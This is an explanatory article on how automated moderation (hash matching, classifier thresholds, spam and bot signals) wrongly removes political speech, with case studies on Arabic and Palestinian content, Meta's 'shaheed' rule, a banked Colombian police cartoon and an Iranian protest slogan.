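# Legitimate political speech wrongly removed by automated moderation

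## How automated moderation works and how it goes wrong

Automated moderation uses software to detect posts or accounts that may break a platform's rules, or to act against them, with or without later human review. All the large social networks rely on it. The software can take a post down, show it to fewer people (demotion), or restrict or disable the account that published it. Sometimes it acts against a post that broke no rule, an error called a false positive or wrong removal. These errors affect lawful political speech, including satire, protest announcements, campaign material, and posts in languages for which engineers had little training data.

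Automated moderation predates the current interest in AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, traces it from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through tools that recognise copies of known child abuse images, to the machine-learning systems that Facebook described in 2017. In 2020 platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and relied more on software, and EFF complains that this emergency measure became permanent. Platforms rely on software largely because of volume. Users post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, employs thousands of reviewers. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals of posts and accounts happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the content.

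### From upload to appeal

In a hypothetical case, an opposition volunteer uploads a photograph of the president nine days before a presidential election, with the caption "He called the people of the north vermin. On Sunday we clear him out." The caption repeats an insult to condemn it and asks people to vote.

The platform first computes a digital fingerprint of the photograph, called a hash, and compares it with a matching bank of hashes from banned images and videos. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds near-copies. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple perceptual hash. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on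 whether the square is brighter or darker than the average, which produces a string of 25 digits. Two pictures match if the difference between their strings is within a limit the platform sets.

A fingerprint records what a picture looks like, not what it depicts or why someone posted it. In Ofcom's example, similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example closer to politics, with three images: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar at the top, and a version in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the correction. What happens after a match varies. Meta describes software that acts on close copies, while *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*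 (2023), from GIFCT, an industry forum whose members share fingerprints of terrorist material, describes a match as a prompt for each company to review the post under its own rules.

Suppose the photograph matches nothing. The post then goes to a classifier, a machine-learning model that engineers have trained on posts already labelled by people. The classifier returns a score for how likely the post is to break a particular rule, such as the one against hate speech. At Meta the model only predicts, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human. That decision turns on a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, gives the example of a platform that blocks an image if the model is more than 95% confident that it shows a nipple and more than 80% confident that there is no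 baby in the picture. (A score of 0.95 does not guarantee that 95 out of 100 such removals are right. Somebody has to check.)

Platforms can send unclear cases to human reviewers. Meta ranks these cases by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Managers set the threshold between human review and automatic removal, and they do change it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

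The volunteer's caption has the word "vermin" next to a group of people, followed by "clear him out". If the caption scores 0.96 and the threshold is 0.95, the platform removes it.

The removal can also bring a strike against the account. Meta's *Restricting accounts* describes the penalties for most violations on Facebook. The first strike brings a warning, the next five remove access to features such as posting in groups, and the seventh blocks all posting for a day. From the tenth onward, each strike brings a 30-day block, so one imposed nine days before a vote would outlast the campaign. On Instagram, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta limits live broadcasting and disables an account once its strikes reach a set number, but does not suspend accounts temporarily for policy violations. (The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and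 is funded by Meta but independent in its decisions.) Meta's *Content posted by repeat violators of our policies* includes accounts with several recent violations among those whose content it demotes, so one wrong removal can also reduce the audience for later posts in which the software found no violation.

After Meta removes a post, it notifies the user, tries to name the rule it applied, and usually offers an appeal, according to Meta's *Taking down violating content*. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike, but the post has still lost the readers it would have had in the meantime.

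The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its 2026 case on disabled accounts, and many of the commenters believed that software had decided both the bans and the appeals. Comments come mostly from people with a grievance, so they are weak evidence of how common this belief is. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

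### Systems that do not read the post

The volunteer could also lose the account even if no classifier scored the caption. Anti-spam, anti-fraud and bot-detection systems use behavioural signals such as how fast an account posts or loads pages, how old it is, where its users log in, and which other accounts do the same thing at the same moment. Meta's *Spam* policy forbids posting, sharing or engaging "either manually or automatically, at very high frequencies", whatever the content. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* guideline demotes people and Pages that push the same content at high rates through many seemingly separate accounts.

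By these measures, an honest campaign looks much like a spam operation. Volunteers open new accounts in the same week and paste the same polling-station link into dozens of groups. Several staff members may log in to one account from different cities. Viewing content too quickly can also get an account flagged. In October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a US protest group, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that an AI tool was viewing profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which resembled bot traffic. Meta called the suspension a mistake.

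These errors need a different kind of check, because a reviewer who reads every post on an account and finds them all harmless still doesn't know whether the account behaved like a bot. A volunteer who pastes one link into 80 groups by hand may really have broken the spam rule, in which case the objection is to the rule itself.

Facebook also removes far more spam than hateful content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives 366 million spam removals at the start of 2025, against 3.4 million removals for hateful content. If only 1% of the spam removals were wrong, those errors would outnumber all the removals for hateful content. Most of that spam surely has nothing to do with politics, and no published figure gives the political share. Figures for disabled accounts need the same caution. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes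 in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year and that many of the decisions are inexplicable. But most of those accounts are probably fake, since Facebook removed about 1 billion fake accounts in the same early-2025 period.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 election posts, of which 1% break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and the platform removes whatever the classifier flags. Engineers sort the outcomes into a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

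| | Post breaks a rule (10,000) | Post breaks no rule (990,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **System removes it (18,900)** | True positive, a correct removal: 9,000 | False positive, a wrong removal: 9,900 |
| **System leaves it up (981,100)** | False negative, a missed violation: 1,000 | True negative, correctly left alone: 980,100 |

Three rates come out of the table, each with a different denominator.

- Precision is the share of all removals that were correct: 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%.
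- Recall is the share of all violating posts that the system caught: 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all rule-abiding posts that the system wrongly acted on: 9,900 out of 990,000, or 1%.

If a classifier catches 90% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, more than half of its removals can still be wrong. This happens when rule-abiding posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. Out of 10,000 posts, the classifier would

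wrongly remove 99 and correctly remove 90. Overall accuracy, which the glossary in Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* defines as the proportion of all cases a tool predicts correctly, doesn't reveal the problem, because the classifier would score 98.9%, slightly less than the 99% scored by a system that removed nothing.

Precision falls as violations become rarer. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. In the last two rows, the platform has raised its threshold, with recall reduced to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1% for illustration.

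| Posts that break a rule | Threshold | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | original | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 0.2% | original | 1,800 | 9,980 | 200 | 15% |
| 0.1% | original | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| 1% | raised | 7,000 | 990 | 3,000 | 88% |
| 0.1% | raised | 700 | 999 | 300 | 41% |

The 0.2% row is close to a real figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, though this is a share of views and the example uses a share of posts. The same report gives a precision of around 91% across Facebook. To reach 91% in the first row, with recall still at 90%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 rule-abiding posts.

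Raising the threshold from the first row to the fourth cuts wrong removals by nine-tenths and triples the missed violations. A model that better separates violating posts from legitimate ones can reduce both kinds of error at once. For any given model, though, *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, says that tuning the tool to catch more violations usually means catching more innocent posts too. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

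Accounts that post often are likely to have more legitimate posts removed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a campaign account that publishes 40 rule-abiding posts a day would lose about 12 of them in a month. If every removal carried a strike and none were reversed, that would be enough for Facebook's 30-day block. Meta does not attach a strike to every removal, so a real account would accumulate them more slowly. But errors also cluster, because a campaign slogan that triggers the classifier will trigger it every time it is posted.

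The three rates also differ in how hard they are to measure. To measure precision, a platform can have people review a sample of its removals again. Meta's *Precision* describes this method, with a third person deciding when two reviewers disagree. Measuring recall requires searching the posts the system left up. In the example, about one in 981 of those breaks a rule, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly one. An outsider cannot measure either rate properly without the platform's own records. In its advice on accrediting tools that detect terrorism and child abuse material, Ofcom asks developers for evidence that they have tested the false-positive rate and other appropriate metrics. The other metrics matter because a false-positive rate can be misleading on its own. The classifier in the example would have a rate of 1%, which sounds excellent.

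### Wrong by which standard

All these figures assume that someone has already decided which posts broke a rule. Three sets of rules are in play, and they disagree.

Platforms judge their moderation errors by their own rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume*, for example, counts content that Meta removed although it complied with the company's Community Standards. Meta also restricts content because of local law. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), in the second half of 2025 it restricted more than 27 million items for this reason that did not break its own standards, in some countries automatically. Most online content that people call illegal never reaches a judge, and Feerst argues that a company usually has to guess what a court would say.

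The human-rights standard comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The treaty binds states, but the Oversight Board applies the test to Meta through the UN's guiding principles for business. McConnell thinks a US First Amendment analysis would yield similar principles. The test does not protect all political speech. The Board has held that figurative or rhetorical threats in political speech should stay up, but in June 2026 it upheld a permanent ban on an account that had posted a journalist's face under a bullseye.

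Whether it was wrong to remove the volunteer's caption depends on the standard applied. If the platform forbids comparing people to vermin but allows users to quote such language in order to condemn it, the removal was wrong under the platform's rule. If the country also has a law against insulting the president, blocking the post there was correct under national law. It was still wrong under the human-rights standard, because the post criticises a head of state's own words before an election and threatens nobody. If the platform instead banned the word whatever the purpose, the same removal would count as correct in its statistics and its reported precision would rise, but the volunteer would be silenced just as before.

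Feerst warns against mistaking a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem. People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so engineers can measure how often the software gets it right. If 50 people cannot agree on whether a post is hate speech, automation only produces the disputed answer faster. The warning is fair, but many removals are wrong by any reading of the platform's own rule, and better software or a higher threshold for removal would reduce those errors.

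### Why political speech is hard for software

Political speech often repeats other people's words. Journalists quote a minister's slur to report it, and opponents repeat it to condemn it, so both posts share most of their words with the original. Satirists state the view they are mocking in the first person and trust readers to recognise the joke. In each case, the speaker's identity or a few words reverse the meaning. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that machines struggled with such small differences.

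Newer models do better. Meta says the systems it began introducing in 2026 recognize more context, including slang and regional code words, and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. But its published examples concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and none involves irony or political quotation.

SCL argues that software with only the post and some data from the platform will always lack context, and that for many offences, guilt or innocence depends on facts from outside the platform. Slogans show the difficulty best because their meaning changes with place and date. "Clear him out" is an ordinary slogan before a vote. If a gunman had fired at the president the night before, a human reviewer in the capital would read the caption differently, but a model trained before the shooting would score it the same as before unless someone had supplied it with the news.

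## Arabic and Palestinian political speech on Meta's platforms

Arabic on Facebook and Instagram is the best-documented case of automated moderation failing in one language. The record starts with internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), disclosed to US regulators and Congress. News organisations reported on them in October 2021.

### What the 77% figure measures

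People still quote those documents as showing that Facebook's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure comes from an internal review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, dated December 2020. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* words the finding a little differently, saying that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), a reprint of an Associated Press story, gives the same percentage but attributes the errors to human moderators. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

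Neither article states what the 77% is a share of. It is almost certainly the share of flagged posts that were wrongly flagged, which would mean a precision of 23%. Read literally, the Associated Press wording describes a false-positive rate, with moderators flagging 77 out of every 100 inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorism. That can't be right, because it would have made Facebook close to unusable in Arabic, yet people in the Middle East and North Africa were spending more time on it each day than users in any other region.

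A classifier with a terrible precision of 23% can still leave nearly all ordinary posts alone. Suppose that one Arabic post in 1,000 promoted terrorism and that the classifier caught 90% of those. Its precision would be 23% if it wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the other posts.

Flagged posts are not always deleted, since a human may review them first. Human review may not have helped much in the case of Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, who found in 2020 that he could no longer livestream on Facebook. Algorithms had flagged as promoting terrorism a 2017 post in which he criticized a conservative cleric in Egyptian Arabic, and human reviewers had agreed. According to WIRED, an internal investigation of a set of his posts found that staff had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time.

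Press accounts disagree about what another leaked figure measures. The Associated Press story carried by Arab News (2021) reports that Facebook admitted error in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, while WIRED applies "nearly half" to appeals by the owners of disabled advertiser accounts. Both versions cover only appealed decisions, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all decisions was probably lower.

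The documents are more useful for explaining the causes of errors. Locally recruited staff in Casablanca reviewed most Arabic content. Many varieties of Arabic are mutually incomprehensible, and one document described errors on content from outside North Africa as "virtually guaranteed". Reviewers' decisions also serve as training data, so when a Moroccan reviewer misreads an Iraqi post, the classifier is trained on that mistake. A 2019 document estimated that properly training a hate-speech classifier for one market took 4,000 manual reviews a day. The Arabic study found that Facebook "barely" had enough content to train and maintain its Arabic classifier.

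*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) opens its argument for more accountability with the leaked finding. That finding describes the software of 2020, however, so it doesn't show how well Meta's current classifiers handle Arabic.

### May 2021 and the BSR report

Five months after the internal review, a war sharply increased the amount of Arabic content Facebook had to moderate. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, led to clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque and then to eleven days of rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli air strikes. Palestinians who posted about these events complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts and restricting their accounts.

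On 11 May, users reported that Instagram was blocking the hashtag #AlAqsa. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the company apologized and said its algorithms had mistaken the mosque for the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group. BSR, a consultancy that later examined Meta's internal records, found instead that an employee in Meta's outsourced services had added #AlAqsa to a hashtag blocklist while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the brigade. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results. Because the error was in the blocklist, a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it, but a second person checking the new entry might have. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve additions to such lists.

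*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) describes a campaign of one-star reviews by angry users that pulled the Facebook app's rating in Google's store from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Some users also wrote in an ancient form of Arabic script without dots, which the moderation software could not read.

The BSR report resulted from a separate mistake. Reviewers had removed an Egyptian user's repost of an Al Jazeera report on threats by the armed wing of Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza. After reviewing the case, the Oversight Board asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, which published its findings in September 2022.

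BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. More violating posts stayed up in Hebrew because Meta lacked this classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis, and it missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

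The report names several likely causes of the wrong removals in Arabic:

- Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect.
- Its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects and whose training labels probably repeated the reviewers' mistakes.
- On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta did not have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

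Wrong removals also left users with strikes, and BSR found that these stayed in place if the user did not appeal.

BSR concluded that Meta's conduct had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and political participation. It found no evidence of intentional bias, but it did find unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking rules and systems affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. Its comparison of Arabic and Hebrew is seriously limited because it adjusted for the number of speakers but not for how much they posted. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers during the crisis, an equally accurate system would have made about twice as many mistakes per user. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and it published no error rates because it judged that Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure. The missing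 Hebrew classifier is firmer evidence of unequal treatment because it does not depend on estimated rates.

Meta stressed that its response was not an admission of any finding. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that described things it was already doing. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it started using a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after measurement. The company dropped two other recommendations for lack of resources or priority. One was to tell users more precisely why they had received a strike, and the other was to track how common hate speech against particular groups is. Meta was still working on a count of the posts it removes under its own rules at governments' request.

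### A lower threshold for the Palestinian territories

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reported a five- to tenfold increase in comments on Instagram in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner et al., 2023), managers tightened the automatic filters for hateful and violent comments. Such comments kept appearing, and one manager said they came especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there.

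Meta normally hid a comment when its software was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, it lowered that threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, and later to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. A comment that scored 30% would then have stayed visible if its author was in Lebanon but been hidden if the author was in Ramallah. US senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Zuckerberg that December.

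The comments that Meta hid only because of the last threshold cut scored between 25% and 40%. If those scores were accurate probabilities of a violation, between 60% and 75% of these comments broke no rule. The scores may have been inaccurate, especially in a dialect that the classifiers probably handled badly. The thresholds alone don't show how many comments Meta hid, and because they applied to hiding comments, not removing posts, they don't show what share of posts Meta removed.

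Meta made the change because many of the comments were violent or harassing and were getting past the ordinary threshold. But Meta employees objected that the company had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. A location-based threshold also exposes people to more wrong decisions because of what other people in their area write.

Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts. In December 2023, the Oversight Board examined two videos from the conflict and found that the lower thresholds had led Meta to remove content that should have stayed up, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024).

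### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

The best-known count of suppressed posts from autumn 2023 comes from Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation. In October it posted a call in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok for evidence of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Researchers checked screenshots and notifications, and excluded cases that lacked evidence, were off-topic or might amount to incitement. That left 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

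The headline number includes suspended accounts, blocked features and suspected demotion as well as removed posts and comments. Some cases are hard to defend under any rule. Instagram used its policy on adult nudity to remove a photograph of a dead father holding his dead daughter, although both were clothed. Human Rights Watch says that in hundreds of cases the platforms treated a neutral mention of Hamas as a violation of the policy on dangerous organisations.

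This evidence can't be used to calculate an error rate, which would require a random sample of Meta's removals or of posts about the conflict. The researchers instead had reports from people who believed Meta had wronged them, saw the call for reports, and emailed. They then excluded cases in which Meta might have been right. The ratio of 1,049 to one isn't a reliable measure of bias either, because an organisation's followers and their friends are not a cross-section of users. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, but still calls the censorship "systemic and global". Similar errors in more than 60 countries suggest a common cause, but they don't show how frequent the errors were.

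The sample is also weak evidence about Arabic, because most of the content was in English. Poor dialect routing can't explain why Instagram removed the English phrases "Free Palestine" or "Ceasefire Now".

Meta cited its spam policy most often in these cases. Human Rights Watch argues that such slogans are clearly not spam. The slogans themselves aren't, but Meta's spam rule covers high-frequency posting whatever the content. One user said Meta removed their comments as spam within a few hours at first, and almost instantly by the next day, which sounds like an automated system reacting to an account. Screenshots of a comment can't show whether its author had just pasted it under 50 other posts, and that repetition may have broken the rule.

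Some removals may also have started with government requests rather than software. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli prosecutors sent social media companies 9,500 takedown requests between 7 October and mid-November, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and platforms complied in 94% of cases. Meta does not tell users when a government has asked for a removal, so those who sent in screenshots could not have known whether a government had requested theirs.

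### "Shaheed" and the cost of a bad rule

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" would have removed legitimate speech even if automated systems had applied it perfectly. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for accident victims and soldiers killed in war, and it is a given name in some communities. Meta bans praise of people and groups on its list of dangerous organisations and individuals, and it treated every use of "shaheed" for someone on the list as praise. It made no exception for news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation.

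The list draws heavily on US terrorism designations and includes Hamas, which has both a political and an armed wing. A local journalist who reported the death of a Hamas official and used the customary word would therefore have broken Meta's rule. Meta would have counted the removal as correct in its statistics, just as removing the volunteer's caption would count as correct under a blanket ban on "vermin".

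In 2020 Meta began to reconsider its rule against calling a listed person "shaheed", but it reached no agreement, and in February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. It told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In March 2024 the Board called the ban disproportionate and recommended ending it. Under the Board's proposal, Meta would remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence. The signals are a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or a call for others to do so), and a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, reporting and condemnation should stay up. The Board had nearly finished this opinion when Hamas attacked Israel. It delayed publication to check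 whether the advice still held in a war, and decided that it did.

Meta had suggested six signals, including military language and references to looting or arson. It tested the shorter list of three on real posts and agreed to adopt it in July 2024. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that initial results indicated the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately.

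The Board's data team later tried to measure the effect of the change. The daily number of Facebook and Instagram posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after it. This is consistent with the old rule having suppressed a lot of speech, but a before-and-after count can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the news, because people write "shaheed" more often when more people are dying. The figure also excludes posts with smaller audiences and doesn't show how many of the new posts were reports, mourning or real praise of terrorists.

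Even under the ban, some posts praising people on Meta's list stayed online. *Shaheed*, published by CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes examples from a set of 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that the group's systems had marked as highly likely to be antisemitic. This sample has the same weakness as Human Rights Watch's. CyberWell looked where it expected to find violations, so it cannot show how often Meta missed them. Together, the two collections show that Meta removed harmless uses of the word while missing harmful ones, which makes it hard to call its moderation simply too strict or too lenient.

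### Other languages, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

Arabic had classifiers and a large team of reviewers, which many other languages lacked. Facebook told WIRED that in 2021 it offered its service in more than 110 languages, had reviewers for just over 70, and had automated detection of hate speech and terrorism in just over 50. The obvious danger in languages without detection is that Facebook misses violations. Engineers struggled to detect domestic workers' reports of abuse by employers because Facebook could not flag words in Tagalog, the main language of the Philippines, according to MPR News. In Afghanistan, Facebook had not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, so users could hardly report hate speech or know what the company prohibited.

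Researchers call languages with little training data "low-resource". EFF cites recent studies of four such languages by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group, as evidence that the inequalities persist. A company that has no classifier for a language will miss violations, as Meta did in Hebrew. A weak classifier that is allowed to remove posts will also remove some posts by mistake, so adding one can reduce missed violations but increase wrongful removals. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reports that Meta lacked the processes for checking accuracy in Hebrew that it had for Arabic.

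In 2025, Magdy and colleagues published the most detailed recent study of Arabic posts. In late May 2021, one of the researchers, who had about 10,000 Facebook followers, had asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. After discarding incomplete submissions, the team had 448 posts, 82% of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that Facebook had removed it.

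At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33%. Neither view reached seven annotators on the rest. The annotators also judged 50 posts with obvious answers, included as a quality check, and got 94% right. They recognised hate speech against Jews and other groups, often even when they personally thought the post should stay up. This makes it difficult to attribute the result only to solidarity with the posters.

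The 53% is not Facebook's error rate, because the posts came from volunteers, 93% of whom considered Facebook highly biased, and only 4% of the submissions came from Palestine. About 41% of the posts concerned the Palestinian resistance and its figures, including Hamas. The summary the annotators used prohibited support for groups engaged in terrorist activity, but Meta decides which groups count as terrorist, and many annotators may not have put Hamas in that category. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement could come from a biased algorithm or from annotators who understood the rule differently. The 53% probably includes both clear mistakes by Facebook and posts that Meta's rule did forbid. Two-thirds of the participants had appealed, but only 16 of the 448 submissions came from someone who had succeeded in getting a restriction lifted.

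Only Meta could provide a current error rate for Arabic. In its "shaheed" opinion, the Oversight Board asked Meta to share the results of its classifier tests in a form that outsiders could compare across languages and regions. Meta replied in 2024 that it would keep testing its classifiers but did not intend to collect and share these results. It has since published an overall precision of about 91% for Facebook, but this figure could hide a much higher error rate for Arabic. If Arabic posts made up 5% of removals and half of those removals were wrong, overall precision would still be about 91% as long as precision across all other languages was about 93%.

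## A police cartoon, a protest slogan and the removal of satire

A classifier scores each post separately, so even a weak Arabic classifier gets many posts right. A matching bank repeats a single decision, so if reviewers add a harmless picture to a bank of banned ones, the software removes every copy it finds. A more accurate model would not prevent this, just as it would not have prevented Instagram's blocking of #AlAqsa.

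In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta's software deleted the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

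### How one mistake became many

Human reviewers choose the pictures for the banks. Under the rule on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree on a picture before the software files its hash in a bank for one part of the rule. The cartoon went into the bank for criminal organisations because, Meta said, a reviewer had entered it by mistake.

Requiring two reviewers gives less protection than it seems to if their mistakes are not independent, and they probably aren't. If each reviewer wrongly banked 5% of harmless pictures, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly bank only one harmless picture in 400. But two reviewers who work from the same guidance, and who both see uniformed men beating somebody without knowing about the protests, may well misread the drawing in the same way.

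Each bank has its own settings, which determine whether the software deletes a match, covers it with a warning screen, or leaves it alone because the bank holds pictures that reviewers have cleared. The settings also determine whether the software checks only new uploads or searches existing posts too. The Colombian comment was 16 months old, so Meta must have been searching old posts. Such searches make a wrong entry far more damaging, since one search can remove copies that people posted over several years.

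### Why 210 successful appeals did not stop it

Of the users whose copies Meta removed, 215 appealed and 210 won, a reversal rate of 98%. The copies were identical and broke no rule, and Meta eventually reversed all the removals, so it was also wrong to reject the other five appeals. The rate therefore slightly understated the share of wrong decisions, although such rates usually overstate it. The user whose case reached the Oversight Board was apparently one of the five whose appeals failed. Meta rejected that appeal but changed its reason for the removal from the rule on dangerous organisations to the one on violence and incitement.

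Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. The Board disclosed only that the number was significant.

A successful appeal restores one post, but the picture stays in the bank and the software deletes the next copy. Meta had a system that raised an alert when users won many appeals over the same banked picture. An alert about the cartoon reached Meta's engineers at around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board brought up the case, Meta had still not reviewed the cartoon or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for reviewing it.

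The Board made three recommendations, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, gives the company's answers:

- The Board wanted Meta to recheck banked pictures that drew many appeals and many successful ones. Meta agreed in part. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals. Reviewers can then move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank, so that the software leaves future copies alone.
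- The Board also wanted a time limit for getting wrong entries out of the banks. Meta promised to work towards standards for each bank but rejected a universal one. For some established banks, it said, teams already pulled out heavily appealed items within 48 hours.
- Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, broken down by rule. It argued that figures for one component would mislead, because a later step may correct an earlier error.

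The circuit breaker would have helped in Colombia, where 98% of appeals succeeded. If set to trip after ten successful appeals, it would probably have tripped by the eleventh appeal. Meta would still have had to separately restore the copies it had already deleted.

Meta's argument against publishing error rates is weaker. Later steps do correct some errors, but in this case they corrected errors on 210 posts without fixing the cause. An error rate for the bank could have exposed the problem. Error rates also matter for elections, because Meta says some rules require teams to fill banks before high-risk periods such as votes.

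### A slogan that literally calls for death

In the Colombian case reviewers misapplied a rule. In Iran a moderator followed the internal rule correctly, and the rule was the problem.

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in which his beard formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but is commonly used by Iranian protesters to mean "down with Khamenei". Another user reported the post as hate speech, and a human moderator removed it under the rule against violence and incitement.

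The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) describes the internal guidance behind that decision. Meta generally allowed people to write "death to" someone, because it did not regard "death" as a method of violence. It made an exception for people in a confidential list of high-risk categories, including heads of state, election candidates, journalists and activists. Moderators had to remove "death to" posts against anyone in these categories, whatever else the posts contained. Meta did not mention this in its public rules.

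Meta's software then automatically gave the author a strike and, because of earlier strikes, blocked them from posting anything for seven days and from posting in groups for 30 days. Meta told the author only about the seven-day block. The author appealed within hours, but an automated system gave the appeal low priority and later closed it without anyone reading it. Meta restored the post in August, after the Board had selected the case. By then both blocks had ended, and the government's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, around which critics organise protests against compulsory headscarves, had passed.

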